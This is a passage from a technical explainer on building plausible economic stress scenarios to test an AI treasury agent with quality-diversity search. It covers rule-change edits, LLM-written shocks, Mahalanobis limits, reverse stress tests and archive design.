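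The timing of payments also matters, because a company can fail for lack of cash while it waits for money that will eventually arrive. In a thesis on interbank networks, Kusnetsov extended the Eisenberg–Noe model to debts that fall due at different times and showed that models with a single due date can underestimate the risk to the system. Each debt in the simulation should therefore have a due date, and each bankruptcy should have a delay before creditors get their share.

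Some networks have more than one solution. If two firms owe each other 10 and own nothing else, it is consistent for both to pay or for neither to pay. The algorithm above starts from full payment, so it finds the solution with the largest payments, which *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* also uses. *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) gives an efficient way to find the solution with the smallest payments. Either would do for a stress test if every scenario uses the same one, because otherwise a single scenario could have two different losses.

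### A new rule as an edit

Some rules change a number, such as the size of a deposit. Others change a permission, for example by forbidding the agent to lend to firms without a credit rating, and others change wording, such as the definition of "cash". A change to a number or a permission can be written as a short record of the item that changes, its new value, the date of the announcement and the date the change takes effect. One legal document may need several such records. For example, a proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would change the starting date of the American bank stress test, the date of its market shock and the calculation of an allowance for dividends.

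The record needs both an announcement date and an effective date, because advance notice gives the system time to act. Harrald's sanctions scenario takes effect at one minute past midnight with no notice, while the stress-test proposal came out in November 2025 and the Federal Reserve expected comments until late February. In the treasury example, the rule is announced on day 0 and applies from day 15. Bonds that the agent sells to replace the 5 in cash bring in 9 percent less on day 15 than on day 0. Removing the notice period could help or hurt the agent, depending on how it would have used that time.

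A rule change can also affect several parts of a simulation. The margin rule changes the cash balance, the tool that places orders and the check that runs before each payment. If the designer updates only one, the agent may fail because of an inconsistency that could not occur outside the simulator.

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in tests for software agents. It presents ProEvolve, a program that produces successive versions of an online shop or an airline booking service. ProEvolve represents the service as a graph. The points are pieces of data, such as a customer or order number, and the links are relations between them or tools that lead from one to another. An edit to the graph can add a capability, add a shortcut through several existing links, or remove something. For example, letting customers buy now and pay later requires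 new records for the loans, links that determine who qualifies, and new tools at the checkout.

ProEvolve starts each edit from the current version, leaves unrelated parts alone and updates everything connected to the change. A language model proposes the edit, and the system then generates the code. It discards a version if the graph is no longer consistent, the code does not run, or the result does not match the intended edit. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 tasks, and 20 versions of the airline service with 300 tasks. They also found that methods for giving agents a memory, developed for unchanging settings, often reduced the number of tool calls but made agents complete fewer tasks after a change. A treasury agent that relies on stored margin rules from last year could have the same problem.

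*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases its edits on changes that developers made to real tools. Liu and colleagues examined 515 servers that offer tools to language models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By the latest versions, developers had modified or dropped 54.6 percent of the original tools. Liu and colleagues sorted the changes they saw into 11 types of edit, which apply to whole tools, their parameters or their descriptions. A language model then chose suitable edits for 123 servers and rewrote the source code. One edit to a railway tool added a minimum price to ticket searches and explained where to look up station codes.

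Twelve language models attempted 201 tasks before and after such changes. GPT-5.4's task-completion score fell by 13.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4 percent. New and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools had almost no effect.

A generator of regulatory shocks could similarly take its types of edit from past regulation. The result on redundant tools also suggests that many random rule changes would test nothing, because the system doesn't rely on what they change. An objective would let the search concentrate on harmful edits. Neither benchmark searches for such edits, and both change the service between tasks, so an agent sees only one version during each task. To include a notice period, the simulator would have to hold both the old and new versions and switch between them mid-run.

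### Shocks written by language models

A language model can make meaningful changes to a rule such as "cash includes deposits that the company can withdraw within seven days", whereas random noise would only produce spelling mistakes. The model receives the current rule and an instruction, such as "narrow a definition", "extend the rule to subsidiaries" or "halve the notice period", and returns new wording with a record of its numbers and dates. A program passes the record to the simulator. The instructions serve the same purpose as the 11 edit types in *MCPEvol-Bench*, and the search could pick one at random each time it copies an elite.

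When a language model writes the scenarios, the main risks are that the words and numbers disagree and that the model keeps writing the same shock. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2026) measured both problems. Two small language models wrote recession scenarios for seven large economies. Each model was meant to write 840 scenarios, using 30 hand-written prompts and four combinations of background material for each economy. A scenario contained figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, an explanation, and a list of the industries most at risk. The model also had to state how far each figure was from a baseline in the prompt, so that a program could check its subtraction.

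OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna got the subtraction right in every scenario that passed automatic checks on format and coherence, but its recessions were very similar. The prompts gave a range for how far growth should fall short of the forecast and told the model not to default to the middle, yet the average shortfall was within 0.2 percentage points of the middle.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, varied the depth of its recessions four to seven times as much. But in 89.5 percent of its accepted scenarios, at least one stated change contradicted the figure beside it by more than half a percentage point, so it is hard to tell how much of the variety comes from different recessions and how much from bad arithmetic.

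Soleimani then removed the ranges from GPT-5.6-luna's prompts. The average shortfall in growth shrank from 3.85 to 2.20 percentage points, and the scenarios became less than half as spread out. Without the ranges, the model wrote mild, similar recessions, which is the opposite of what a search for varied failures needs. Even with the ranges, the ten most damaging scenarios all came from one prompt, about a currency and funding crisis in emerging markets.

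In the two more severe groups of scenarios, Soleimani also found no significant link between how grave the explanation sounded and how far growth fell. A second language model judged the tone, and no economists checked its judgements, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on arithmetic. If the finding holds, a committee that reads only the explanations could approve a scenario whose numbers are far milder than its explanation suggests.

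Soleimani concludes that language models should write the story and name the affected industries, while people prescribe the severity. In a quality-diversity search, the algorithm could instead set the size and date of each shock. The language model would write a rule or an explanation to match, and a program would reject the text if its numbers differed from the algorithm's. Larger models may well be more varied and more consistent than the two that Soleimani used, but the check takes so little effort that there is no good reason to leave it out.

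### Changing and combining shocks

Leaving the wording aside, the treasury scenario comes to nine numbers.

| Shock | What the search can vary | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bond prices | size of the fall, days to the lowest price, share in the first five days | 10%, 20, 70% |
| Failure of A | A's own assets, share lost in bankruptcy, day of failure | 10, 20%, 10 |
| Margin rule | deposit, day of announcement, day of effect | 5, 0, 15 |

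These numbers have different units, so the same amount of noise would be trivial for one and enormous for another. The usual remedy is to rescale each number's permitted range to run from 0 to 1 before adding noise. The width of each range should depend on which values are plausible.

The search could store the failing firm as a label and switch to another firm with a small probability each time it copies a scenario. If it stored firms A, B and C as the numbers 1, 2 and 3 instead, it would treat B as lying between A and C, although the firms have no such order. Alternatively, it could store a separate loss of assets for every firm, so that any of them might fail, or several at once.

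A search can also add or remove shocks. MAP-Elites can handle scenarios with different numbers of shocks because it only has to copy a scenario and change the copy. CMA-ME and CMA-MAE sample candidates around a moving central point, so every scenario must have the same set of numerical parameters. For these two algorithms, a size of zero can represent a missing shock. For example, a margin deposit of 0 is the same as no new rule. Wording has no numerical form, so both algorithms would have to keep the text fixed while they varied everything else.

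A search can also combine two scenarios. It might take the bond price path from one elite and the bankruptcy from another. The parts must be consistent, and they can easily conflict. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 test, for example, Treasury yields fall in the recession and rise sharply in the market shock. The test can include both because it applies them to different parts of a bank's business. A simulation in which every firm trades the same bonds needs a single price path, so the combined scenario should inherit the whole path from one parent.

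The shocks may also affect each other. In the Federal Reserve's test, the failing counterparty is the one whose default would cost the bank most after the market shock has changed the value of their contracts, so changing the market shock can change which counterparty fails. *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (2026) describes a network in which debts grow with market losses. If B had to hand over extra collateral whenever bonds fell, a fall of less than 14 percent might make it fail.

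Harrald sets the combined effects of shocks by hand. In his digital bank run, depositors try to withdraw half of a bank's uninsured deposits within 48 hours. If funding also freezes, he raises the figure to between 60 and 80 percent within 72 hours. These are one practitioner's estimates, and covering every pair in a library of 30 scenarios would mean making them for 435 pairs. A simulator can calculate the combined effect of any pair, but only through connections that someone has built into it.

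### Choosing the measures

In finance, quality-diversity search has so far mostly varied trading strategies rather than shocks. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to find trading programs for nine combinations of volatility and liquidity. *Decomposing Financial Market Dynamics via Mechanism Analysis in an Evolutionary Multi-Agent Simulation* (2026) varies the strategies of simulated traders, including in conditions modelled on 2008. The search made the strategies more diverse but did not make the simulated market more realistic. There is no established set of measures for economic shocks.

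*GoAnt* (2026) searches for signals that predict prices. It allows a measure only if a program can calculate it without using future returns, which determine the objective. The same principle is useful for stress tests, because a measure that repeats the objective wastes space in the archive. If the treasury search used total loss as both its objective and a measure, it would keep a set of mild scenarios only because they were mild.

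The share of the loss that comes from each source describes the type of disaster and not its size, because doubling every loss leaves the shares unchanged. An engineer can use the shares to distinguish a company that depends too much on bond prices from one that lends too much to a few firms. This makes them useful even though the principle, applied strictly, would rule them out because they depend on the same losses as the objective.

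When shocks interact, the share of the loss due to each one becomes ambiguous. With the 15 percent fall in bonds, the company loses 14.2. It would lose 9 without A's failure and 4 without the bond fall, which leaves 1.2 that neither shock would have caused alone. The simplest convention is to assign each loss to the asset that lost value, so the 1.2 counts as a counterparty loss. Rerunning the scenario without each shock in turn is more informative but multiplies the number of simulations.

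Speed of onset is a second candidate, because a slow crisis gives a system time to react, while a fast one tests its automatic responses. It could be measured by counting the days until half of the final loss has occurred. Harrald's scenarios range from a 48-hour bank run to a five-year climate transition, so equal intervals would put most of the fast ones in a single cell. Progressively longer intervals, such as a day, a week and a month, would separate them better.

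The number of simultaneous shocks is easy to count, but a search could inflate it with trivial ones, for example by filling the cells for three shocks with scenarios that add a price move of 0.1 percent and a margin deposit of one euro. To prevent this, a shock might count only if removing it would change the company's capital or free cash by at least 1. The margin rule passes this test because it affects cash. It would fail a test based on capital alone, and if the objective measured only capital, harsher versions of the rule would score no higher. The objective therefore has to reflect every limit that the agent must respect, including any limit on cash.

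For simplicity, suppose the objective is just the capital lost. Four intervals for the share of loss from market prices, four for the speed of onset and three for the number of shocks give 48 cells. In the original scenario, bonds account for 6 of the 10 lost, or 60 percent. Half of the loss has occurred by day 10, when A fails, and all three shocks count, so the scenario goes into the cell for a market share of 50 to 75 percent, an onset of 8 to 30 days and three shocks.

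The version in which bonds fall by 15 percent has a market share of 63 percent, reaches half of its loss on day 10, and still has three shocks, because B's failure is a consequence rather than an imposed shock. It therefore belongs in the same cell, where, with a loss of 14.2, it replaces the version with a loss of 10. A fall of 16 percent would replace it in turn. A fall of 20 percent would reach half of its loss by day 7 and land in the cell for faster crises, but the search could bring it back by putting 60 percent of the fall, instead of 70 percent, in the first five days. Without a limit on the size of the shocks, the search will keep making them larger.

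## How are generated shocks kept plausible?

If nothing limits the treasury scenarios, the search will soon find one in which bonds become worthless, firms A, B and C go bankrupt on the first day and repay nothing, and a new rule ties up all the company's cash. The company loses €80 million, four times its capital, whatever the treasury agent does, so the scenario gives the developers nothing to fix. It would also push more useful scenarios out of the archive.

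A useful limit has to apply to the whole combination of shocks, because shocks that are believable alone may not be believable together. If separate limits let bonds fall by up to 20 percent and any of the three firms fail on any day, the search will choose the largest fall and the earliest failures together. *A Three-Factor Hull—White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (Qadi, Schröder and Medda, 2026) notes that random draws can also pair a sharp rise in interest rates with implausible inflation or asset prices.

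### How supervisors choose scenarios

Under international guidelines, bank supervisors should use severe but plausible scenarios, but the guidelines don't prescribe a method. Supervisors normally use a few hand-written scenarios, which a committee can debate, but a search produces thousands, too many for a committee to debate. A few scenarios can also miss many harmful shocks, because the same shock may ruin one bank and enrich another.

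*Designing Market Shock Scenarios* (Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, selects shocks from past data for two invented firms with opposite positions in interest rates. It starts with about 300 three-month changes in rates and leaves out any that would push today's rates below zero. For each firm, it keeps the worst 1 percent, or three scenarios. It then groups the six by similarity and keeps the most typical member of each group, which leaves two. In one, rates rise as they did in the three months to April 2022, and firm A loses $1.48 billion while firm B gains $1.50 billion. In the other, from September 2002, rates fall, and A gains $1.59 billion while B loses $1.29 billion. A supervisor who used only one of these scenarios would have thought one of the firms was safe.

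Like quality-diversity search, this procedure looks for scenarios that are both damaging and different from one another. But it searches for damaging scenarios first and removes near-copies afterwards, so it cannot use one scenario it finds to reach another. Its main shocks come directly from the historical record, which keeps them plausible but rules out any larger than past ones.

Supervisors have to rely more on judgement when a risk has little history, as with artificial intelligence (AI). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that the Bank of England was analysing a range of AI scenarios to inform its stress tests and working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. The Bank was also developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might all react the same way and make a crisis worse.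 Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario about the most capable AI models.

The Bank of England has not decided whether AI will be the subject of its next exercise covering the whole financial system, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Its current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also gives a reason to test combinations of shocks. It warns that the financing of AI is tying markets together, which makes it more likely that several weaknesses will cause trouble at once.

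### A limit on the distance from normal conditions

Thomas Breuer and three co-authors proposed a way to judge combinations automatically in *How to find plausible, severe and useful stress scenarios* (2009). They measured how far a scenario lies from normal conditions and looked for the largest expected loss within a fixed distance. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how much each price usually moves and which prices usually move together:

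D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x lists the changes in a scenario, μ lists the average changes, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of changes varies together. With two changes, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²),

where z₁ and z₂ are the two changes in standard deviations from their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them.

Suppose the treasury simulation tracks share prices as well as bond prices. Over 20 days the average change in each is zero, the standard deviation is 4 percent for bonds and 8 percent for shares, and the correlation is 0.6. The designers allow distances of up to 3.

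| Bonds | Shares | Distance | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8% | −16% | 2.24 | yes |
| −8% | 0% | 2.50 | yes |
| −8% | +16% | 4.47 | no |
| −12% | −14.4% | 3.00 | yes |
| −15% | −18% | 3.75 | no |

In the first and third rows, both prices move by two standard deviations, but the third row is twice as far from normal because shares usually fall when bonds do. If the changes follow a bell curve, their probability density is proportional to exp(−D²/2), which makes the third row about 1,800 times less likely than the first. The fourth row contains the largest fall in bond prices that the limit allows.

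A limit of 3 would hide an important result from the previous section, even though only about one 20-day period in 90 would exceed it under the bell curve. After A's bankruptcy, firm B fails only once bonds have fallen by slightly more than 14 percent, so a search that cannot go beyond 12 percent would never find B's failure.

The right limit also depends on the number of variables, because small deviations add up. With the 28 variables of the Federal Reserve's recession scenario, a typical period would have a distance of about 5, so a limit of 3 would reject more than 99.9 percent of ordinary periods.

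Abdymomunov and colleagues raise two further objections to Breuer's method. First, it assumes an elliptical distribution, in which equally likely scenarios form an ellipse around the average. It therefore treats a rise of 8 percent in bonds and 16 percent in shares and a fall of the same size as equally plausible, although markets often fall faster than they rise. Second, it returns only the worst scenario. A quality-diversity search would remove the second objection by looking for the worst scenario in every cell, subject to the same limit, but the first would still apply.

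### Stretching past observations

Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, calls a scenario plausible if it resembles the most likely way to suffer a loss of a given size. This definition takes into account the losses that shocks cause as well as the shocks themselves, while the Mahalanobis distance depends only on the shocks. Deo uses large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with how very rare events come about. When a rare event happens, it nearly always happens in the most likely way, so a plausible scenario should resemble that way.

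For a large loss u, the theory gives

P(loss > u) ≈ exp(−κt(u)).

The function t(u) grows with the loss, at a rate that depends on the individual shocks. Each combination of shocks that produces the loss has a decay constant, which is larger when the probability shrinks faster. The constant κ is the smallest of these decay constants, and plausible scenarios should resemble the combinations that have it.

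Deo's generator doesn't need to calculate these combinations. It takes past observations, written as positive numbers, and stretches them:

1. Choose a stretching factor s greater than 1.
2. Multiply each number zⱼ in an observation by s raised to the power log(1 + zⱼ) / log(1 + z_max), where z_max is the largest number in that observation.
3. Calculate the loss for each stretched observation and keep those above the chosen threshold.

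For example, if an observation has losses of 3 and 1 and the stretching factor is 4, the larger loss has an exponent of 1 and becomes 12. The smaller loss has an exponent of log 2 / log 4, or one half, so it only doubles to 2. The exponents account for some kinds of loss producing extreme values much less readily than others. Deo proves that, for large enough losses, this stretching makes disasters more common without changing which combinations are most likely to cause them.

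In a simple case, where the chance of a large shock shrinks exponentially with its size, a stretching factor of 2 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to roughly one in a thousand. A few thousand observations would then be enough to produce some examples.

Deo tested the generator on a simulated reinsurance market with 30 firms and on networks of 30 banks that settle their debts by Eisenberg and Noe's method. The generator used between 250 and 1,000 observations. Deo compared it with a Gaussian copula, a common statistical model that had the correct distribution for each risk but joined the risks with bell-curve correlations. In the reinsurance market, Deo set the threshold at a loss that only one scenario in 1,000 exceeds. The copula produced no such losses in 100,000 draws, when about 100 were expected. The stretched observations closely matched the true distribution of losses,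 the share of firms in distress, and the concentration of losses.

These results are strong for simulated data, where Deo knew the true answer. The method has not yet been tested on real crises, and its proofs require losses to grow roughly in proportion to the shocks once the shocks are large. Losses may not follow this pattern for a treasury agent that changes its strategy during a crash.

Deo's generator poses a more basic difficulty for quality-diversity search because it concentrates on the most likely route to a large loss. If the agent is most likely to fail because of bond prices, but could also fail because of a rarer combination of a bankruptcy and a new rule, nearly all the generated scenarios will be about bonds. The generator could supply the archive's first scenarios, and the search could then look for the rarer routes.

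### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and is a search for the conditions that would cause it, so nobody has to choose a limit in advance. In the bond and share example, the closest scenario in which B fails is a 14.3 percent fall in bonds and a 17 percent fall in shares, at a distance of 3.57. A committee can then look at this scenario and decide whether it is too remote to worry about.

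Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, work from a narrower starting point. They fix the fall in one type of asset and look for the most likely changes in the others. If the changes follow a bell curve, the answer is

μ₂ + Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹(s − μ₁),

where s is the imposed change, μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages, Σ₁₁ is the variance of the first asset, and Σ₂₁ is its covariance with the others. In the example this comes to 1.2 times the change in bond prices. If bonds fall by 10 percent, the most likely fall in shares is 12 percent.

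The treasury search could use this formula to vary bond prices alone and fill in share prices to match. That would prevent contradictory scenarios, but a given fall in bonds would always come with the same fall in shares. To restore some variety, the search could draw the share price from the values that the bell curve makes likely for that fall in bonds.

Sparviero and Viola also offer a version that doesn't assume a bell curve. It finds past days on which the first asset moved by about the required amount and averages the other assets' moves on those days. An average cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged, so every daily move stays within the range of past moves. The total can still be unprecedented, because the method spreads a long fall over many days. A 30 percent fall over 20 trading days is about 1.8 percent a day, and the record may contain many days like that. However,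 a month of moderately bad days can differ greatly from a one-morning crash, especially for a system that needs time to react.

### Sampling widely and working backwards

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch central bank used exploratory modelling, a method that makes fewer assumptions about what is likely (Kwakkel, Auping and van den End, 2026, *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*). They drew 10,000 combinations of changes in six financial variables, including share prices, the euro's exchange rate and the price of bitcoin. They set a minimum and maximum for each variable and treated every value in between as equally likely. A statistical model of the euro area then predicted growth and inflation a year after each shock.

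Kwakkel and colleagues picked out the scenarios in which growth ended at least one percentage point below normal and inflation was more than one point away from its target. They then worked backwards from these outcomes, using an algorithm that repeatedly trimmed the ranges of the six variables to find a region with a high concentration of them. In one version of the model, the region combined share price falls of 30 to 50 percent with a rise in the euro. A person can turn such a region into a story, such as one about investors fleeing to safe assets.

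The results depended heavily on the model. A large version produced no bad outcomes, a medium one produced 16, and a small one produced 864. Kwakkel and colleagues conclude that models which closely fit past data tend to understate extreme outcomes. Their appendix weakens this conclusion, because the large model produced many bad outcomes when they estimated it with a different statistical method. Either way, plausible shocks aren't enough if the simulator underestimates their effects, so it would be sensible to run the treasury scenarios through more than one model of the market.

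Exploratory modelling resembles quality-diversity search in that both produce many scenarios without requiring estimates of how probable they are. However, Kwakkel and colleagues drew all their scenarios before looking at any results, and only 16 of the 10,000 simulations with the medium model produced bad outcomes. A quality-diversity search would have copied and varied those 16 scenarios as it found them, while still looking for other kinds of bad outcomes.

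The independent draws, however, show what share of a region leads to bad outcomes, so engineers can tell whether a failure needs a precise coincidence or happens across a wide range of conditions. An archive can't show this, because the search deliberately collects failures. Engineers could use quality-diversity search to find a failure and then draw scenarios at random around it.

### Invalid scenarios and unavoidable failures

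People who test robots and vehicles have to deal with impossible scenarios as well as unlikely ones. A random change might put two bottles in the same place, or make a margin rule take effect before it is announced. The search could discard such scenarios, but if most changes produce one, it would waste most of its computation.

A program can instead repair an invalid scenario by replacing it with the valid one that differs least from it. Suppose the search has the margin rule announced on day 12 but taking effect on day 10. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squared differences, moves both to day 11. A program can repair implausible market moves in a similar way by shrinking them towards the average. The last row of the table above has a distance of 3.75, so multiplying both falls by 3/3.75, or 0.8, brings it to the limit of 3 and produces the fourth row.

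The program should repair each scenario before simulating it, so that the archive records what the repaired scenario does. Repaired scenarios tend to cluster at the edge of what is allowed. For example, every rule announced after it takes effect would become a rule with no notice. If notice periods matter, the search should therefore vary the length of notice directly and keep it at zero or above.

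Another way to avoid invalid scenarios is to search within a generative model, a program that has learned from examples to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic scenario. The search varies only the list. If the model is a linear formula that reproduces the averages and covariances of the data, a scenario's Mahalanobis distance equals √(z₁² + z₂² + …), where z₁, z₂, … are the numbers in its list. A neural network can learn more complicated patterns than an ellipse, but it can also produce unrealistic scenarios when the search moves to lists unlike those used in training.

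Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues combined both techniques in 2021 to generate kitchens for the game Overcooked. A neural network produced layouts that resembled human designs, and a second program repaired them so that the players could complete their task. Economic scenarios are harder to repair because nobody has a complete list of the rules that a valid crisis must obey.

Even a valid scenario can be unfair. If a car swerves into another's path from a metre away, the crash reveals nothing about the second driver. *Dynasto*, which tests automated driving in a simple highway simulator, therefore counts a crash only if the other car left enough room when it changed lanes or braked. When both cars are in the same lane, the required gap in metres is

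(v_f² − v_l²) / 10 + 0.2v_f + 5,

where v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l that of the leading car, in metres per second. The first term is the difference between their braking distances, the second is the distance travelled in a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the third is a fixed margin. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, 10 metres is enough. If the follower is doing 29 and the leader 20, the gap must be about 55 metres.

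The distance rule guides the search as well as filtering its results. *Dynasto* trains the other car by trial and error to cause crashes, with a large reward for a valid crash and a penalty for breaking the rule. This produced more valid failures than an earlier method that rewarded every crash equally. A second search, which varied starting positions and speeds, raised the number by a further 60 to 70 percent.

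Finance has no equivalent of a braking distance, but one can ask whether any reasonable system would have done better. Suppose the developers write a few simple reference agents and run them in every scenario. The search then tries to maximise

(loss of the treasury agent) − (smallest loss of any reference agent).

One reference agent might sell half its bonds once prices have fallen by 5 percent. In the original treasury scenario, it would sell on day 5, when bonds are down 7 percent. If selling costs nothing, it loses 5.1 on bonds, which is 0.9 less than the other agent's loss of 6. In the scenario where everything collapses on the first day, it has no time to sell. Both agents lose 80, so the difference is zero and the search does not favor that scenario.

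The reference agents must not have more information than the agent under test. With perfect foresight, one of them could sell everything the day before any crash, and every failure would look avoidable. Conversely, a better agent may be able to avoid a failure that a few simple reference agents cannot, so the archive should label such failures instead of deleting them. Kwakkel and colleagues made a similar comparison by rerunning one model without the central bank's response to the economy. The number of bad outcomes rose substantially, which shows that the response had been preventing some of them in the model.

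### What if the filter removes the event that matters?

Critics can object that the most important crises are the ones nobody considered plausible. The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed partly because its scenario was milder than the real fall in house prices. A filter built on past data would have the same weakness across thousands of scenarios.

In the data that Kwakkel and colleagues used for the Dutch study, which begin in 2000, the worst quarterly fall in share prices was 24 percent, but they allowed falls of up to 50 percent, in line with international guidance for banks. All 16 bad outcomes in the medium model came from falls of at least 30 percent, so they would have found none of them if they had limited share prices to the historical range.

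The objection applies most strongly to limits estimated from past data, such as a maximum Mahalanobis distance, which are also the easiest filters to automate. It applies less to rules that remove only impossible events, such as requiring that payments add up or that a law not take effect before it is announced. It also applies less to tests of whether a failure was avoidable, because they don't depend on how often anything has happened before.

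Designers can use severity as a measure instead of a filter. Severity is how far a shock is from normal conditions, for example its Mahalanobis distance. The designers divide severity into bands and add it to the archive as another dimension. An extreme scenario then can't replace a mild one, because they belong to different cells. This approach appears to be untested for economic shocks, but an ordinary quality-diversity algorithm is enough to implement it.

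The next table applies it to the treasury company, with the same standard deviations as before. To keep the calculation short, we assume that A always fails and repays half its debts, and that the treasury agent does nothing. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Distance | Largest fall in bonds | Firms that fail | Capital lost | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 8% | A | 8.8 | 11.2 |
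| 2 to 3 | 12% | A | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 to 4 | 16% | A and B | 14.9 | 5.1 |
| 4 to 5 | 20% | A and B | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 to 6 | 24% | A, B and C | 21.1 | −1.1 |

With a limit of 3, the developers would have seen only the first two rows, in which the company keeps at least 8.8 of its 20 in capital and nobody except A fails. The full table shows B failing in the third band and C in the fifth. C's failure makes the company insolvent, which happens when bonds fall by about 23.2 percent, at a distance of 5.8. This is the figure a reverse stress test is meant to find, and the archive contains it along with the milder cases.

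People still have to decide which bands matter, but they can do so after seeing the results and change their minds without repeating the search. Supervisors already compare real events with the severity of a stress scenario. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee notes that recent moves in energy and financial markets had not reached the level of its 2025 stress test.

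Severity describes the shocks, not the damage they cause, so it doesn't duplicate the objective. The most valuable scenarios would be in the lowest severity bands, where ordinary conditions cause a large loss.

Using five bands would increase the treasury archive from 48 cells to 240, and the search would need more simulations to fill them. The highest band also needs an upper limit, or the search will drift towards total collapse in that band. The distance depends on the quality of the data used to calculate it. If market moves followed a bell curve, a distance of 5.8 would occur about once in 20 million 20-day periods, but real markets produce extreme moves far more often. The bands can therefore rank scenarios by severity, but they don't show how probable those scenarios are.

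New rules are harder to place on such a scale. A covariance matrix needs many past observations of the same variables, and a margin rule that has never existed has none. The distances in the table also leave out A's bankruptcy, which is itself a large shock. Designers could give each type of shock its own scale, for example by comparing a new deposit with the largest increase regulators have imposed, or a notice period with the shortest on record. Experts would have to set these scales by hand and could get them wrong. If the search uses severity as a measure, such a mistake would put a scenario in the wrong band, where someone could still find it, whereas a filter would delete it.

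## How is an archive of scenarios kept and revised?

A scenario in the wrong severity band does little harm if someone can find it, run it again and move it. To make this possible, the archive must record more than a score. The table shows the record for the treasury scenario in which bonds fall by 15 percent. It assumes two invariants: the company's capital must not fall below zero, and its free cash must not fall below €10 million.

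| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Settings | bonds −15% and shares −18% over 20 days, 70% of the fall in the first five; A owns 10, loses 20% in bankruptcy, fails on day 10; deposit of 5, announced on day 0, in force on day 15 |
| Random seed | 4182 |
| Simulator version | 2.3 |
| System version | treasury agent 14 |
| Measures | 63% of the loss from bonds, half of the loss by day 10, three shocks, distance 3.75 |
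| Objective | 14.2 |
| Margins | capital 5.8, free cash 5 |
| Parent | scenario 317 |
| Date of last run | 3 December 2026 |

The seed is the number that starts the simulator's random draws, so the same seed reproduces the same market. With the seed and the two version numbers, an engineer can repeat the run, or change only the agent and compare the results. The margin here is the distance between the system and a bound, not the deposit in the margin rule. It needs its own field because the objective measures capital lost and doesn't include cash. A scenario that loses almost no capital could still leave the company with 9 in free cash, a margin of −1. The parent is the stored scenario that the search copied to make this one. An engineer can follow the chain of parents to see which change of settings made a harmless scenario harmful.

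### Grids, Voronoi cells and archives without cells

The number of cells in a uniform grid grows exponentially with the number of measures. If each measure is divided into ten intervals, four measures give 10,000 cells and six give a million. A search with 10,000 simulations could therefore fill at most every cell of the first grid and 1 percent of the second.

In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) fix the number of cells in advance. Their program spreads that many centres through the space of measures, and each scenario belongs to the Voronoi cell around its nearest centre. To place the centres, the program draws many random points, assigns each to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

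They compared this with a grid by testing a simulated robot in a maze, using the robot's positions along its path as measures. Each search ran 200,000 simulations.

| Measures | Cells in the grid | Grid filled | 5,000 Voronoi cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | too many to store | – | 36% |

These percentages make the grid look worse than it was. With 20 measures, the grid held about 5,200 solutions and the Voronoi archive held 2,000. A second experiment, with a six-legged walking robot, gives a better reason to avoid huge grids. With six measures, the best gait reached 0.47 metres per second in both archives. With 24 measures, the best gait reached 0.44 in the Voronoi archive and 0.16 in the grid. MAP-Elites picks parents at random from the whole archive, so the more elites there are, the less often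 it picks a good one.

Nikolaidis warns that with many measures, all the new scenarios may land in the same large Voronoi cell. The cells' centres must also lie where scenarios can exist. If the treasury measures were the shares of the loss due to bonds, bankruptcies and new rules, they would have to add up to 100 percent, and three random numbers almost never do. Vassiliades and colleagues had the same problem in the maze, where a robot cannot jump from one side to the other between two time steps, so they drew only paths that the robot could travel.

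Grids and Voronoi cells both need limits for each measure before the search starts. Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues point out in *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) that people often have to find these limits by experiment. Limits that are too narrow exclude good solutions, and limits that are too wide create cells that nothing can fill.

An archive without cells avoids this by admitting scenarios based on how far they are from those already in it. Novelty search with local competition, the forerunner of MAP-Elites, worked this way. In *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, Cully and Demiris (2017) describe the method's first application, which produced 1,000 kinds of virtual creature that differed in height, mass and number of working joints. But its novelty archive kept the first solution of each type, even when a better one came later.

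A later version let a better solution replace its nearest neighbour, which wore away the edges of the archive. Good solutions are often easier to find in the middle, so solutions at the border gradually gave way to slightly better ones further in. Cully and Demiris propose a stricter rule with a minimum distance *l*:

1. If the nearest stored scenario is further away than *l*, admit the newcomer.
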